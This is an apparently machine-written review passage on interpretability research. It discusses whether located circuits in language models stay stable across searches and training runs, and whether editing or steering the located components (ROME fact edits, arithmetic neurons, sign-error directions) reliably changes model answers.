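Circuits whose connections differ between searches can still have similar effects. In *CircuitSteer* (2026), two searches on Gemma-2-2B for circuits related to sycophancy had an index of 0.58, but the directions calculated from them for changing the model's behaviour were nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97.

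### Training the model again

All these experiments search a fixed network. Another test is to train the same design from different random starting weights and look for the components again. A head's number within its layer can't be used to match heads between the resulting models, because swapping two heads along with their weights leaves a model unchanged. Researchers can still compare a head's layer, its role and the size of its effect.

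Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, trained a 48-layer transformer five times on modular arithmetic alone, where numbers wrap around at 97, so that 60 + 50 gives 13. In each run, they patched attention heads at the answer position and measured the change in the logit difference. The scores of the top five heads varied little between runs, with standard deviations below 0.05.

The stable scores suggest that training repeatedly produces a few heads with similar influence. However, Zhang and colleagues describe the recurring heads as the same ones "or their architectural equivalents", so the heads may not have stayed in the same layers. The models also learned a closed set of 97 numbers and no language.

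The location was less stable in a language task. Rivière and Trott (*Start Making Sense(s)*, 2025) studied how Pythia-14M uses context to interpret ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Across nine training runs, the model improved at about the same time, and attention from the ambiguous word to the preceding word rose most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head that attended most to the preceding word was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the others. Rivière and Trott ablated the relevant heads only in the main release, so the comparison across runs covers attention but not causal effects.

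Given these results, there would be no reason to expect the same two head numbers in Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B if the models had been trained from unrelated starting weights. The match therefore probably reflects shared weights or a shared starting point, and it doesn't show that a newly trained model would have its operand heads in the same place.

### What a repeat study of addition would report

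The most detailed evidence of instability comes from tasks involving names, verb agreement and comparisons of years, much of it in GPT-2 small, which can't add. The studies of addition by Rai and colleagues and by Li and Subramani used larger models but relied on gradient estimates. Kisako and colleagues found that arithmetic circuits resemble each other more than they resemble circuits for grammar, and that this pattern is generally stable across five models. This finding compares different tasks, so it doesn't show whether a second search on the same task would return the same connections.

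A repeat study could avoid gradient estimates by patching whole components. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads and 32 MLP layers, so patching each one at the last token takes 1,056 runs per pair of prompts, or about half a million short runs for 500 pairs. The researchers could save each run's score and resample the scores thousands of times without rerunning the model.

The study would report each component's average effect with a confidence interval, and how often the component enters the circuit across at least 100 resamples. A head selected in every resample is a firmer finding than one selected in 55% of them. The study would report the Jaccard index at several fixed circuit sizes, along with the value expected by chance, and test every circuit on new problems. It would analyze problems like "25+7=" separately from questions in words, and sums with a carry separately from sums without one, before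 combining any of them. It would also repeat the analysis with other reasonable metrics, contrasting prompts and replacement values.

Measuring only the overlap between the components that two searches find would miss some agreement. In Llama-3-8B, heads 3 and 31 of layer 15 can both carry the third operand, so each search might select a different one. The study should therefore also test whether replacing either head's output changes the answer in the same predicted way. To compare training runs, researchers would probably need to train smaller models, and would have to match heads by the operand they carry.

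## Whether a located component can be used to change the answer, 2023 to 2026

Two studies, one on facts in 2023 and one on sign errors in 2026, found that knowing where a behaviour arises in a model is a poor guide to how easily one can change it. Both directly tested the assumption that changing the component that produces an answer should change the answer. Researchers often rely on this assumption to check a location, by editing the component they found and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as intended.

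### Editing facts away from where tracing finds them

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they repeated Meng and colleagues' noise-based tracing, restoring the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time.

They then replaced each fact with a false one using ROME, Meng and colleagues' editing method, which changes one weight matrix in one MLP layer. They repeated the edit at nine different layers and scored it as

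rewrite score = (P(after) − P(before)) / (1 − P(before))

where P is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raises P from 0.02 to 0.99 scores 0.99.

ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default. Facts with a stronger tracing effect at that layer were not easier to edit there. The correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score, which measures how well an edit worked, was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

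This is partly because the edits nearly always worked, with an average score of 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last. That leaves little variation within a layer for tracing to predict, and the 94.7 percent probably reflects mainly the difference between the last layer and the rest. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of relation with other editing methods, metrics, models and datasets, so the high scores are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

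Editing layer 6 had a high success rate, and it changed many facts that tracing had placed in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. A successful edit at layer 6 is therefore not evidence that the model stored the fact there.

One reply is that tracing identifies which activations restore the true answer when noise hides the subject, whereas editing tests which weights can be changed to produce a false answer from a normal prompt. An edited layer may add a vector to the residual stream that is large enough to outweigh everything the other layers contribute.

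To test this, Hase and colleagues made the editing task more like tracing. In a variant they call Fact Forcing, the prompt has a noised subject and the edit must restore the true answer. Tracing effects then correlated with editing success but explained only a small part of the variation. Editing an early-to-middle layer for every fact still worked better than using the tracing results to choose layers.

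Adding a vector at layer 25 that raises the logit of 33 by 20 would probably make a model answer 33 instead of 32 to 25+7, and 33 to many other problems, whatever layer 25 normally does. An intervention is evidence that arithmetic happens at a location only if it works better there than an equally strong intervention elsewhere, or if it changes the answer in a way that researchers predicted and that depends on the problem.

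### Training only the located parts

*Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* uses path patching to locate the parts of LLaMA2 to train. Path patching replaces one component's output with its output on another prompt and holds all other components at their original values. Here, the other prompt replaced the operator with a filler, so "42 plus 34 is equal to" became "42 nothing 34 is equal to". This search would miss a head that copies 42 regardless of the next word.

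Fewer than 5 percent of heads markedly affected the right answer's logit, and these heads attended mainly to the operands and the operator. Replacing the important heads and MLP layers with their averages lowered accuracy by around 70 percent.

The researchers then fine-tuned as few as 32 of the 1,024 heads in LLaMA2-7B on mathematics, which updates about 67 million parameters, or 1 percent of the model. They report that training only these heads matched and sometimes exceeded the gains from training the whole model, with much less effect on other abilities. But full fine-tuning changes about a hundred times as many parameters, so the milder side effects may come from the size of the update rather than its location. Training 32 random heads from the same layers would separate the two explanations.

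*Memory or Reasoning?* describes a more gradual method. Every component is trained, but each has its own learning rate, which sets how far its weights move at each step:

rate(g) = rate₀ × (s(g) − s(min)) / (s(max) − s(min))

Here s(g) is the component's EAP-IG score, and rate₀ is the rate used in full fine-tuning. The component with the highest score trains at the full rate, and the one with the lowest doesn't train. Because scores can be negative, the formula can also train components with a score of 0, which have no measured effect. If scores range from −1 to 3, these components train at a quarter of the full rate.

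The training expressions contained two or three operations, and every operand and result was a single digit. The table shows Qwen2.5-1.5B's percent accuracy on longer expressions.

| Training | 4 operations | 5 operations | 6 operations | 7 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 29 | 18 | 15 |
| Whole model | 77 | 52 | 30 | 22 |
| Selected components only | 82 | 55 | 32 | 24 |
| Learning rates set by score | 86 | 64 | 45 | 33 |

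With four operations, the advantage over full fine-tuning was 4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 19 points in Llama-3.2-3B, but the Llama model's advantage fell to 3 points with seven operations.

The method also makes most components train more slowly, which can help by itself. When the researchers doubled rate₀, full fine-tuning fell to 12 percent on four operations, while the score-based method still reached 69 percent. A lower rate for the whole model does not explain the entire gain, since full fine-tuning at a fifth of the original rate reached only 73 percent. However, uneven rates might help regardless of which components get the high ones. A run with the same rates shuffled among the components would test this, but none is reported. The reported comparisons also cover only arithmetic, so they don't measure side effects on other abilities.

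Random controls matter here because scaling up random weights also improved the mathematics scores of some models in the MathNeuro experiments.

### Changing a digit with a hundred neurons

In *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama-3-8B give a chosen wrong answer, such as 137 for 120+16. They used the 2023 formula to select 320 MLP neurons from layers 16 to 31. Setting these neurons to zero lowered addition accuracy from 92.0 to 0.3 percent, while zeroing 320 random neurons left it at 92.1 percent.

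They next trained linear classifiers to predict each digit of the sum from these neurons' activations, and ranked the neurons by their weight for each digit. To turn a final 6 into a 7, they set the top 50 neurons for 6 to zero, then set the top 50 for 7 to their average activation on sums that end in 7.

Changing a digit of the answer worked in 81.4 percent of cases for the units digit and 68.1 percent for the tens, but only 39.0 percent for the hundreds, even with 100 neurons per digit. Changing a final 0 to 2 worked 95.2 percent of the time, while changing it to 4 worked only 29.9 percent of the time. Many of the difficult changes were between digits 4 or 5 apart, which are opposite or nearly opposite each other on Kantamneni and Tegmark's ten-step dial. Du and colleagues suggest a connection but did not test it.

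Success on the units digit was lower in other models, at 49.4 percent in Llama-3.2-3B and 42.3 percent in Llama-3-70B. For subtraction in Llama-3-8B, it was 61.4 percent with 150 neurons.

Du and colleagues describe success as an answer that fits the target pattern. If any number ending in 7 counts, the rates do not show how often the other digits stayed the same. They also ranked neurons by how cleanly their activations separate one digit from the others. They report that this worked much better than choosing neurons at random, but not as well as the classifier's ranking. They give no success rate for random neurons.

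A predicted change of digit is better evidence than a drop in accuracy, because random damage would rarely produce it. Such a change links these neurons to particular digits of the answer, but doesn't show that they do the adding. Many of them may only help to output a finished sum. Consistent with this, Yan changed single digits by editing the last token's vector after information about the operands had reached it.

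Du and colleagues also used steering to correct the units digit in 213 of the 388 problems where the model had got it wrong. However, the experimenter has to know the right digit to choose the neurons, so the method can't yet make the model more accurate on new problems.

### One wrong sign in a long calculation

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied written solutions that go wrong because of a single plus or minus sign. One task was to calculate the determinant of a 4 × 4 grid of numbers, which is

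det(A) = a₁M₁ − a₂M₂ + a₃M₃ − a₄M₄

where a₁ to a₄ are the numbers in the first row and each M is the determinant of a smaller grid. In one solution, Qwen-2.5-72B put a minus before the third term. That term should have contributed −120 but contributed +120, so the model answered 323 instead of 83, although every other step was correct. The second task was integration by parts, a calculus rule that introduces a new minus sign each time one applies it.

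The researchers collected 1,528 solutions with a sign error and 1,725 correct ones from five models. They used 1,000 of these to choose layers and set pass marks, and kept the other 2,253 for testing. In each experiment, they replayed a model's own solution up to the token before the sign and compared the logits of "−" and "+". They defined the "sign lead" as the logit of the sign the model had written minus the logit of the other sign.

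The models had always written their most probable token, so the written sign should also have led in the replay. In some cases the other sign led, so the replay did not reproduce the original choice. Agarwal and colleagues therefore limited the layer analysis to cases with a final lead of at least 2 logits, which excluded 377 of the 1,080 determinant errors.

In 70 to 100 percent of the remaining errors, depending on the model and task, the logit lens showed the lead peaking in the last quarter of the layers. The lead peaked equally late when the sign was correct, except in Gemma-3-27B on determinants. On 48 plain subtractions such as 476 − 675, the lead peaked late every time in four models and 22 times in Gemma.

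The largest direct contributions generally came from late MLP layers, such as layers 77 and 79 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B (counting from 0). Agarwal and colleagues call a layer a "stamp" if it pushes towards minus even when the model writes plus, as layer 75 does in Qwen on determinants. They call it an "amplifier" if it strengthens whichever sign the model is about to write, as layer 79 does in Llama.

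They also removed attention heads one at a time, testing 5 to 12 candidates in each model. On the held-out cases, which covered four of the five models, no removal lowered the average lead by more than 0.45 logits or flipped a sign. Removing all the attention in Qwen's layer 77 also did not correct any answers.

However, all these heads are in late layers. A head that tracks which term comes next could be much earlier, just as the heads that carry the operands in Llama-3-8B are near the middle of the network. The result shows that no tested late head writes the sign alone, but the model may still need attention to choose the sign.

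### Reversing the push towards minus

To change the sign, Agarwal and colleagues took the unembedding vector for "−", subtracted the one for "+", and adjusted the result for the final normalisation. This gives a direction d of length 1 in the residual stream. They then edited the output m of two late MLP layers at once:

m′ = m − α(m · d)d

With α = 1, the edit removes the part of the output that favours one sign over the other. With α = 3, it reverses and doubles that part, so a push of 2 towards minus becomes a push of 4 towards plus.

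On the held-out integration problems, this flipped 13 of the 14 minus errors tested in Llama-3.3-70B. The table combines held-out and earlier cases, all with α = 3.

| Model | Minus errors flipped, determinants | Minus errors flipped, integration | Correct minus signs broken, determinants | Correct plus signs broken, determinants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 33/84 (39%) | 33/61 (54%) | 74/126 (59%) | 6/62 (10%) |
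| Mistral-Small-24B | 62/185 (34%) | 69/91 (76%) | 92/147 (63%) | 42/53 (79%) |
| Phi-4-14B | 6/173 (3%) | 4/108 (4%) | 2/176 (1%) | 1/23 (4%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42/121 (35%) | 21/26 (81%) | 131/138 (95%) | 0/72 (0%) |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 11/39 (28%) | 13/35 (37%) | 66/159 (42%) | 0/29 (0%) |

The edit acts on minus signs whether they are right or wrong. In Llama it made 95 percent of the correct minus signs in determinants wrong, so using it for repair would require knowing in advance which signs are wrong. Nine of Llama's 42 flips on determinants also went the wrong way, because the replay already favoured plus and the edit pushed it back to minus.

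The scores cover only the sign. When the researchers let the models continue writing after a strong edit, the solutions often ended without a readable final answer.

A random direction of the same size flipped only 1 of 923 cases. This shows that the direction matters, but it is little evidence about the location. The researchers built d from the logits of "−" and "+", and a random direction among thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to d, so it can hardly affect which sign has the higher logit.

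The same edit also had almost no effect at middle layers. But the formula only reverses what a layer already contributes along d, and middle layers probably contribute little. A fairer test would make an equally large change along d at a middle layer. If that also flipped the signs, the success of the late edit would not be evidence for a late location, just as ROME's success at layer 6 was not evidence that facts are stored there.

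Agarwal and colleagues recorded six predictions for each of five models before testing the held-out cases. Of the 30 predictions, 29 had a pass mark and 23 of those passed, including one for Llama that they label exploratory because they added that test later. Four of the six failures were for Gemma. The paper's main text says the researchers fixed Gemma's layers 58 and 60 in advance, but an appendix says they fixed 55 and 58 and that the held-out data later pointed to 58 and 60. Gemma's flip rates are therefore weaker confirmation than those of the other models.

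### Why Phi-4 kept its signs

One of the predictions that passed was that steering would fail in Phi-4, where the edit flipped only 3 to 4 percent of minus errors. Even so, Phi-4 had the most clearly late decisions of the five models by the logit lens, with 97 percent of its determinant errors and all of its integration errors peaking in the last quarter.

On determinants, the edit lowered the average lead of a wrong minus sign by 8.8 logits in Phi-4, nearly twice the 4.5 in Llama. But in the earlier cases, Phi-4's median lead on determinant errors was 17.8 logits, or odds of about 54 million to one, compared with about 5.5 to 7.5 logits in Gemma, Llama and Qwen. Cutting Phi-4's lead roughly in half still leaves the wrong sign far ahead. Much of the contrast between Phi-4 and Llama therefore comes from counting flips instead of measuring the change in the lead.

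Agarwal and colleagues also point to redundancy, concluding that editing a few layers does not work because too many layers write the sign. Fifteen late MLP layers in Phi-4 push towards the written sign on determinants, and the two edited layers supply only 19 percent of the total push from MLP layers. Replacing the outputs of all fifteen with averages reduced the lead by just 1.34 logits.

The contributions show that the push is spread out, but the averaging experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. In 94 of the 111 Phi-4 determinant solutions used to choose the layers, the sign in question was a minus. An average over similar solutions would also push towards minus, so the replacement may have left much of the original push in place.

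The paper also compares this redundancy to self-repair, but simple addition may explain some of the results. In Qwen, ablating the most important layer lowered the lead on determinant errors by 0.46 logits, and ablating five layers together lowered it by 2.52. Five layers that each contribute about half a logit would produce the same result without compensating for one another.

Stronger edits did flip some of Phi-4's signs. Editing layer 37 alone with α = 12 flipped the sign in 12 of 57 determinant errors. When the researchers calculated a separate dose for each case from its lead and response, editing two layers flipped the sign in 5 of 10 determinant errors and 2 of 6 integration errors.

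The flip rates do not support their suggestion that stamps are easier to overcome than amplifiers. Errors flipped more often on both tasks in Llama, their clearest example of an amplifier, than in Qwen, their clearest example of a stamp. The size of the initial lead fits the results better at the extremes, since Phi-4 had by far the largest leads and Mistral, among the easiest to steer, had the smallest.

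### Where the wrong choice begins

If an error arises in the late layers, replacing their activations with those from correct solutions should repair it. Agarwal and colleagues tried this in Llama, using activations averaged over correct solutions with the same written sign. Patching layer 77 repaired none of 189 determinant errors, and patching layer 79 repaired 8. These layers seem to do much the same thing whether the sign is right or wrong. They help write the sign, but the experiment doesn't show why the model gets it wrong.

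Agarwal and colleagues argue that if the error had formed earlier, the logit lens would have shown it. But the lens can miss information that later layers use, as Khan and colleagues found with the layer 20 MLP in Llama-3-8B. Also, because layer 79 in Llama amplifies a preference for one sign, some earlier component must already favour that sign.

Finding the component that tracks the position in a solution would require patching earlier layers and token positions, using pairs of solutions that match up to the next sign but need opposite signs there. For determinants, one solution could be about to write the second term and the other the third. Patching the component should then change the sign in the predicted direction, even if the component's own output does not decode to "−" or "+".
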